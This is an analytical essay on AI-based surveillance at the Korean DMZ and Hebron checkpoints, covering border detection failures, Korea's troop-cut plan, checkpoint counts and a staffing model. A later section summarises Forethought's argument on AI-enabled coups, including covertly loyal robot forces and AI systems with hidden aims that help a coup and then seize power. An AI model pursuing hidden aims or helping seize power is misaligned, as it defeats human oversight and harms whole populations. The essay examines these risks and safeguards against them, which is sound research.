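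A thermal device detected him again inside the DMZ at 9:17 p.m. Officers assumed he was a North Korean heading south, a reasonable guess because so few people go the other way. They realized their mistake too late for the troops to catch him, and by 10:49 p.m. they had confirmed that he was in North Korea. A thermal image can show where a person is and, after a while, which way he is walking, but not who he is. Face identification might have shown that the officers knew this man, but it would have needed a much clearer picture than a blurred night-time video.

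### How typical are these failures?

The public knows about these crossings in detail because they embarrassed the army. Crossings that go as the army wants lead to no inquiry and get little news coverage. MPR News' *North Korean crosses the heavily fortified border to South Korea* (2025) reports that in July 2025 soldiers identified a North Korean man near the demarcation line and tracked him. DW reported that they then brought him in through a 20-hour operation. The known cases therefore can't provide a failure rate, but they do show where the system fails.

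Kwon and colleagues also question whether an undetected defector counts as a failure. They write that no armed infiltrator has come through the fence since 2000, and that the army spends a great deal of money and manpower to stop about two defectors a year. They want the army to accept that it can't seal 240 km of mountainous border and to concentrate on signs of an attack. They argue that a squad of soldiers would be easier to detect than one man, but a single armed agent could exploit the same weakness in the fence as a defecting gymnast and would be no easier to detect.

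After the swimmer incident, inspectors found that ageing equipment was causing frequent false alarms, and the army planned an AI system for the 22nd Division that would learn to recognise them, Asia Economy reported in 2021. That June, South Korea also said it would speed up the purchase of a robot that patrols on rails, according to Dawn (2022). The gymnast crossed the division's fence six months later, but it is unclear whether any of the new equipment was working there by then. A military official told Yang that no local officer understood what the AI equipment was or how it worked.

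Software that recognises people would address the main cause of the failure in the swimmer's case, because soldiers would have less reason to doubt alarms if most were real. It would not fix problems such as loose screws, undiscovered drains or wrongly set clocks.

### Work that soldiers still do on foot

The sensors stand on the southern fence, about two kilometres from the demarcation line in the middle of the DMZ. Soldiers still go into the zone on foot to search it and keep its paths open. On 21 September 2026 two mines exploded beside a team clearing a patrol path on the western front, injuring three soldiers. The commander of the search battalion reportedly lost a foot (Kim, 2026, *MDL 남쪽 10m의 경고…줄어드는 병력, 다가온 위협*).

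On 5 October the Joint Chiefs announced that North Korean soldiers had laid the mines a little over ten metres south of the line. The mines had been there for at least a year and were plastic, with little metal for a detector to find. Kim, a former soldier who runs a defence research centre at Sungkyunkwan University, argues that machines should go into such places before people do. He also wants surveillance that detects activity such as mine-laying earlier. A sensor that reacts to someone touching the southern fence could not have detected the North Koreans laying mines so far away.

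The army's chief of staff, General Kim Kyu-ha, made a similar proposal in October. According to Bahk (2026), *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*, he said he had told General Xavier Brunson, who commands US forces in Korea, that "robots and drones should go in instead". Brunson agreed, and both wanted thorough testing first. The incident had raised the question of whether four-legged robots could take over some searches and reconnaissance.

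In 2023, before the accident, Kwon and colleagues proposed using armed four-legged robots for patrols and ambushes. The manufacturer Hyundai Rotem had already delivered two unmanned ground vehicles to the army for surveillance and reconnaissance along the DMZ, according to Shukla in *Hyundai Rotem delivers MPUGVs to RoK Army*.

The army chief warned that a robot or drone could stray across the demarcation line and set off an incident. The risk is greatest where the September team was working, because even a small error could take a robot across a line ten metres away. North Korea repeatedly jammed satellite navigation in 2024, disrupting ships and civilian aircraft off the west coast. A robot that relied on the same signals could lose its way. If a robot broke down in a minefield, the army would have to abandon it or send soldiers in to fetch it.

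The army, the Defence Ministry, the Joint Chiefs and United Nations Command are studying how to use such machines safely, and the army is considering testing them first in digital replicas of the terrain. The army chief said the change would take time.

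## How far do these systems reduce the number of people a ruler must rely on?

So far these systems have reduced the number of people a ruler must rely on very little. South Korea plans to station far fewer soldiers on its northern border, but most of those withdrawn would move to bases a short way behind it. In Hebron, the Israeli army staffs more checkpoints day and night than it did before face identification spread there. Some researchers worry that machines could one day let a small group rule without soldiers' cooperation. Those machines would also need to search, arrest and hold ground, which none of these systems can do.

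### South Korea's plan for 6,000 border guards

At a briefing on 7 April 2026, Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back said that South Korea would cut the troops at its front-line posts from about 22,000 to about 6,000. Yun, who covered the briefing for the newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, writes that AI-based surveillance of a wider area would replace a system built around guard posts and barbed wire. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, after the announcement caused alarm, Ahn said on Facebook that 6,000 was a target for around 2040, to be reached after staged reviews of whether the plan would work.

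Segye Ilbo's *육군 'GOP 경비여단' 창설 추진...군단별 DMZ경계작전 일원화* sets out the timetable the army gave parliament on 19 October 2026. The table also includes the one finished item, which Janes reported.

| When | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | New thermal cameras for the 22nd Division and some coastal units | Installed |
| 1 October 2027 | First dedicated GOP guard units, in the areas of the 5th and 22nd Divisions | Planned |
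| By 2028 | Upgrade of the border's cameras and sensors | Not finished |
| By 2031 | AI-based coastal surveillance | Planned |
| By 2033 | AI-based border management system | Planned |
| Around 2040 | 6,000 border guards | Target, subject to reviews |

South Korea's arms procurement agency, which bought the new cameras, told Janes that they work well in bad weather and have reduced the problems caused by false alarms, but it gave no figures.

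Brigades now take turns guarding the fence. The new units would only guard the fence, so the combat troops behind them could concentrate on training. The army will assess the first units before it forms larger guard brigades, according to UA.News' *South Korea plans to create border guard brigades*. The 22nd Division will be a hard test, because the swimmer and the gymnast both crossed its stretch of the border.

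The roughly 16,000 soldiers who leave the fence would stay in the army. Ahn said they would wait at rear bases and move up in an emergency. A Turkish summary of a Korea Herald report, *Güney Kore, Kuzey sınırına yakın asker sayısını azaltıp yapay zeka kullanmayı değerlendiriyor*, says more than 16,000 would be stationed close to the border, ready to deploy quickly. Together with the 6,000 who remain at the fence, they make up the original 22,000, so the plan as Ahn described it would save soldiers' time without taking anyone off the army's payroll.

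The army is shrinking anyway, because South Korea has too few young men. It had about 560,000 active troops in 2019 and 450,000 in July 2025, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), and the number of men eligible for conscription could fall to 100,000 a year by 2045. The drop of 110,000 troops is nearly seven times the number the plan would move off the fence. The machines are therefore mainly a way to cope with a shortage of soldiers.

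Ahn also wants civilians to help secure rear bases and the Coast Guard to take over watching the coast. The state would then need fewer soldiers, but it would still need people to do the work.

The army plans to add fixed remote-fire systems, explosive drones and legged robots on the border. It is also rebuilding guard posts it demolished under a 2018 agreement with North Korea, and plans to equip them with remote weapon stations and drones, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs*. Staffing these posts could offset some of the labour the equipment saves, depending on how many soldiers live in each.

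Critics doubt that technology can make up for the missing guards. Yun notes that North Korea has strengthened its positions along the demarcation line and that its troops reportedly cross it more often, which makes an accidental clash more likely. Financial News (2026) quotes Joo Eun-sik, head of the Institute for National Security Strategy: "AI can assist in surveillance, but it cannot fully replace humans." The article compares the plan with Israel's trust in its Gaza fence before October 2023 and points out that North Korea's army is far stronger than Hamas.

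The comparison with Gaza's thin garrison is only partly fair, because Ahn's plan keeps a large reserve nearby. But that reserve is useful only if it hears of an attack and arrives in time, and in 2021 it took half an hour just to send the alert about the swimmer. The line itself would be sparse. Over 250 km, 22,000 guards come to 88 per kilometre, and 6,000 come to 24. If a fifth of the 6,000 are on duty at once, there are about five per kilometre, some of them in control rooms.

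### More staffed checkpoints in Hebron

The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, has counted checkpoints in H2 several times, starting before there were reports of face identification there.

| When | Staffed day and night | Staffed part of the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 2017 | 18 | 14 |
| December 2018 | 20 | 8 |
| 2019 | 21 | Not given |
| September 2023 | 28 | 4 |
| December 2025 | 34 | Not given |

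The 2018 count comes from OCHA's *The Humanitarian Impact of Israeli Settlements in Hebron City* (2018), and the 2019 count comes from OCHA's *Dignity denied*. Six of the 21 checkpoints in 2019 had towers, turnstiles, revolving doors and metal detectors. B'Tselem had observed face recognition at Hebron checkpoints by then, but OCHA did not mention it, so it is unclear how many of the six had it.

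There were about 30 full-time and part-time checkpoints in total in 2017, 2018 and 2023. The army seems mostly to have turned part-time checkpoints into full-time ones, which takes more soldiers if each checkpoint still has as many soldiers as before.

These counts don't include troop numbers, so the cameras may still have let the army post fewer soldiers at each checkpoint. To staff 34 checkpoints with the soldiers it used for 21, the army would have had to cut the average crew by 38%. No soldier or resident has described a cut like that. Eyad, the resident who remembered two soldiers in a container, said a much bigger building had replaced the container.

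According to OCHA, H2 has about 1% of the West Bank's Palestinians but 34 of the 89 West Bank checkpoints that are staffed day and night. The best-documented use of face identification in the West Bank is therefore in its most densely guarded place. The army guards several hundred settlers who live among Palestinians there, and it probably installed the cameras in Hebron because it already had so many checkpoints in the city, so this doesn't mean that the cameras created a need for soldiers.

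Soldiers in H2 also do work that cameras can't do. OCHA recorded 70 search-and-arrest operations there in 2019. Fatmeh, a mother of four in the Old City, said that about ten soldiers blew in her front door and six doors inside at four in the morning, then left after half an hour. They were looking for two of her sons, who were at another house. Better records might have sent the soldiers to the right address, but the army would still have needed about ten people to raid it.

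In July 2020, soldiers at Checkpoint 56 usually left their post to chase stone-throwers into the streets of Bab al-Zawiyeh, where clashes lasted three to five hours, according to OCHA. The turret the army mounted there two years later could in principle fire at a crowd without anyone leaving the checkpoint. But soldiers were still there in December 2025, when Israeli forces shot dead a 17-year-old boy and a 55-year-old street cleaner during what the army alleged was a car-ramming attack on the soldiers, according to OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Update #348*.

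### Gates and piles of earth

In the West Bank, the army saves more labour with simple barriers than with software. Of the 925 obstacles OCHA counted in December 2025, 89 were checkpoints that soldiers staffed day and night, and 218 were checkpoints they staffed some of the time. The other 618, two thirds of the total, were road gates, earth mounds, roadblocks, walls and trenches. An earth mound needs no guard or database because it stops every car, whoever is driving.

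OCHA counted 288 army gates in February 2025 and 384 that December, including those at part-time checkpoints. Soldiers can lock a gate and drive away, and Palestinians then have to take a longer road. But a locked gate holds up everyone, so the army still needs checkpoints where it wants to let only some people through. In 2025 it also set up an average of 15 temporary checkpoints a week.

### How many people does a remote post save?

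To see how remote control could reduce the number of guards, suppose an army has 100 posts, each staffed by one person day and night. A week has 168 hours, so each post takes just over four people working 40 hours each. If leave, illness and training raise that to about five, the army needs about 500 guards.

Now suppose that each post has a camera and a remote weapon station, and that one operator can watch five posts. The army needs 20 operators on duty at a time, or 100 in all. It also needs 20 technicians to keep four on duty day and night.

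Someone still has to go out when an operator sees an intruder. Suppose the army keeps five response squads on duty, one for every 20 posts. Filling each place in a squad around the clock takes five people, so adding one member to every squad requires 25 more people.

| Members in each squad | Total staff | Change from 500 guards |
|---|---|---|
| No squads | 120 | 380 fewer (76%) |
| 4 | 220 | 280 fewer (56%) |
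| 6 | 270 | 230 fewer (46%) |
| 10 | 370 | 130 fewer (26%) |
| 15 | 495 | 5 fewer (1%) |
| 20 | 620 | 120 more |

With 16 people in each squad, the remote system already needs more people than the number of guards it replaced. Small squads are enough for an army that expects a lone smuggler, but not for one that expects an armed raid.

Remote control would save more people under either of two different assumptions. The first is that soldiers on standby can sleep or train near their vehicles, so two people might be enough to keep each squad position filled. Five squads of ten would then take 100 people instead of 250. The second is that the army may already have had the same squads when it used guards, in which case remote control saves 380 people regardless of squad size. Korea's plan benefits from the first assumption because its reserve can train while it waits.

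The number of posts one operator can handle also matters, and it depends on how often alarms go off. At the rate South Korea's Joint Chiefs measured in 2020, five outposts would produce five alarms every four and a half minutes, so an operator who spent one minute on each would fall behind.

The guns on the Gaza fence come closest to letting a ruler rely on fewer people, because one operator at a time controlled a whole row of towers, though the army also needed lookouts and an infantry reserve.

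Technicians may also be hard to find. *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the army wants AI and robots for maintenance, logistics and medical work because falling birth rates affect its support units too. An army short of mechanics can't replace all its guards with machines that need repair.

### The argument about coups

If a ruler needs fewer soldiers, fewer people can refuse his orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that one person could eventually seize a country with no human supporters. Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI.

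The argument starts from the fact that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power". Someone who stages a coup today has to persuade soldiers to take part. Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers there are mostly loyal to the country's institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. If robots fully replaced soldiers, they could be built to obey a single person, who would no longer have to persuade soldiers to take part.

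Nor would the whole army have to consist of machines. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups, where they could keep other forces from intervening. It describes four ways to get control of such a force:

- A head of state or a general could have the machines designed to put his orders above the law.
- Someone at the company that builds them could secretly make them loyal to himself.
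- A group with much better hacking tools than everyone else could take them over.
- A group with exclusive access to advanced AI could design and build its own force in secret.

Two other works make the same basic point more briefly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says one limit on traditional weapons is that operators "may refuse unethical orders." *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) contrasts a traditional coup, which takes many conspirators, with one that an AI company's executive might carry out with a few trusted researchers.

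Forethought expects armies to be cautious about handing this much force to machines, but thinks that a crisis or the fear of falling behind a rival could overcome that caution. This seems plausible for weapons aimed at a foreign enemy. South Korea's demographic pressure shows that a country can also have strong reasons to automate without an arms race, but its army has given itself until 2040 and planned reviews along the way.

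Another objection is that the machines might not obey the person who planned the coup. Just Security, a website on national security law, argues that complex AI behaves unpredictably and that adversaries can hack it, which would make an army of machines harder to control than well-trained soldiers. These problems make a coup riskier for its leader, but they don't make the machines safe for anyone else. Forethought partly agrees with the objection, and considers that AI systems with hidden aims of their own might help with a coup and later take power from the person who used them.

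Machines may be less able than human troops to deter the rest of the army from intervening. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by creating the impression that they can't fail, which discourages others from resisting. Soldiers may also stand aside because they don't want to shoot their colleagues, and they would have less reason to hold back against robots. A small force of machines might therefore have to defeat troops who would have hesitated to fight a few human battalions.

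Forethought's April 2025 report concerns robots that can do everything a soldier does and AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. A turret that fires sponge rounds when a soldier presses a button is far less capable than either.

### Fewer people can refuse, but each one matters more

Even with a human in the loop, remote control makes a ruler far more likely to get complete obedience, because fewer people have to obey. In the example of the 100 posts, suppose 2% of soldiers would refuse an order, each deciding independently. With a guard at every post, the chance that all 100 on duty obey is 0.98^100, or about 13%. With 20 remote operators, it is 0.98^20, or about 67%. It would also be easier for the ruler to find 100 people he can trust than 500.

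On average, though, the ruler loses the same number of posts either way. Two of the 100 guards refuse, which leaves two posts unattended. Refusals are rarer with remote control, averaging 0.4 among 20 operators, but each leaves five posts unattended, which again makes two.

Soldiers don't really decide alone whether to obey, and the layout of a control room could make refusal more or less likely. Operators who sit together can see a colleague refuse and do the same. But an officer in the room can also replace an operator within a minute, whereas replacing a guard on a mountain takes much longer.

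Remote control can also increase the number of people able to stop a particular shot. The Gaza guns let fewer people guard the fence, but in 2010 a shot from them normally took five people, from the lookout to the operator, whereas an infantryman can fire his rifle on his own. Any of the five could prevent the shot, though the lookout could do so only by not reporting what she saw.

That check depends on the rules that require it. A commander could approve targets in advance or have the second safety catch removed, and the operator would then decide alone. Soldiers who depend on a screen also know less about what they are being asked to do. The soldiers in Hebron who saw a restriction but not the reasons for it had little basis for refusing to enforce it.

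Technicians gain influence too. A technician who maintains the link to 20 guns can disable all of them, on purpose or by mistake, and so can an outsider who steals the technician's password. A ruler who replaces guards with remote guns therefore depends less on the guards' loyalty and more on that of a few specialists, whom he can't easily replace with conscripts.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that the world avoided nuclear war because people kept enough control over the weapons, and raises the question of whether military AI can allow for the same kind of human disobedience. A remote weapon station allows for it if the gun fires only when an operator presses the trigger, but not if the gun is in a fully automatic mode. Replacing 100 guards with 20 operators still leaves people who can refuse to fire, so it affects refusal much less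 than removing those 20 operators does.

Forethought suggests ways to keep people able to refuse orders even when the weapons are fully autonomous. Small groups of machines could report to different junior officers, so that a general could command many of them only through human subordinates. Alternatively, an order to a large group could require approval from several people, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch that works independently of the AI. These measures would offset some of the labour saved, since each approval takes someone's time.

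### Do Hebron and the DMZ resemble a seizure of power?

The systems in Hebron and on the Korean border have very little in common with the forces in Forethought's scenarios, in which robots surround the White House or drones patrol the capital. Those forces would have to move quickly, deal with unfamiliar people and keep the rest of the army away. The existing systems guard fixed places that a state already controls, with its own army nearby.

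Face identification in Hebron works because the army spent years registering and photographing residents, who have to keep passing through the turnstiles to get home. A group that had just seized a capital would have no such records unless it captured the previous government's database. Even then, it could use a face match to learn someone's name but not whose side he was on.

The Korean system depends on a different advantage. It guards a fenced border with almost no civilians, so soldiers can treat a human shape as a probable intruder, which they could not do in the streets of Seoul.

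South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol attempted to rule by force in December 2024, when he declared martial law. The Defence Counterintelligence Command and the Intelligence Command led the operation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of National Defense to Reorganize Military Intelligence and Investigative Agencies*. The ministry plans to reorganise both, partly because the counterintelligence command had gathered so much authority over intelligence, investigations and background checks. Neither command guards the border fence, so replacing border guards with cameras would not have given Yoon a substitute for them. Ahn's plan would also leave about 16,000 soldiers at bases behind the border, where they could take part in a coup or help stop one.

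Hebron more closely matches another of Forethought's concerns, that cheap AI labour could help a government already in power increase its control. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. Blue Wolf eased this shortage on a small scale by letting a patrol of the same size check many more people in a shift.

Soldiers' refusal may matter most when a ruler turns an army on its own citizens, who include the soldiers' relatives and neighbours. Soldiers in Hebron mostly police people with whom they have no such ties. As one safeguard, Forethought tentatively proposes banning the use of fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. The ban would still allow such weapons outside the country's borders, so it would not protect Palestinians in Hebron, who are not Israeli citizens.
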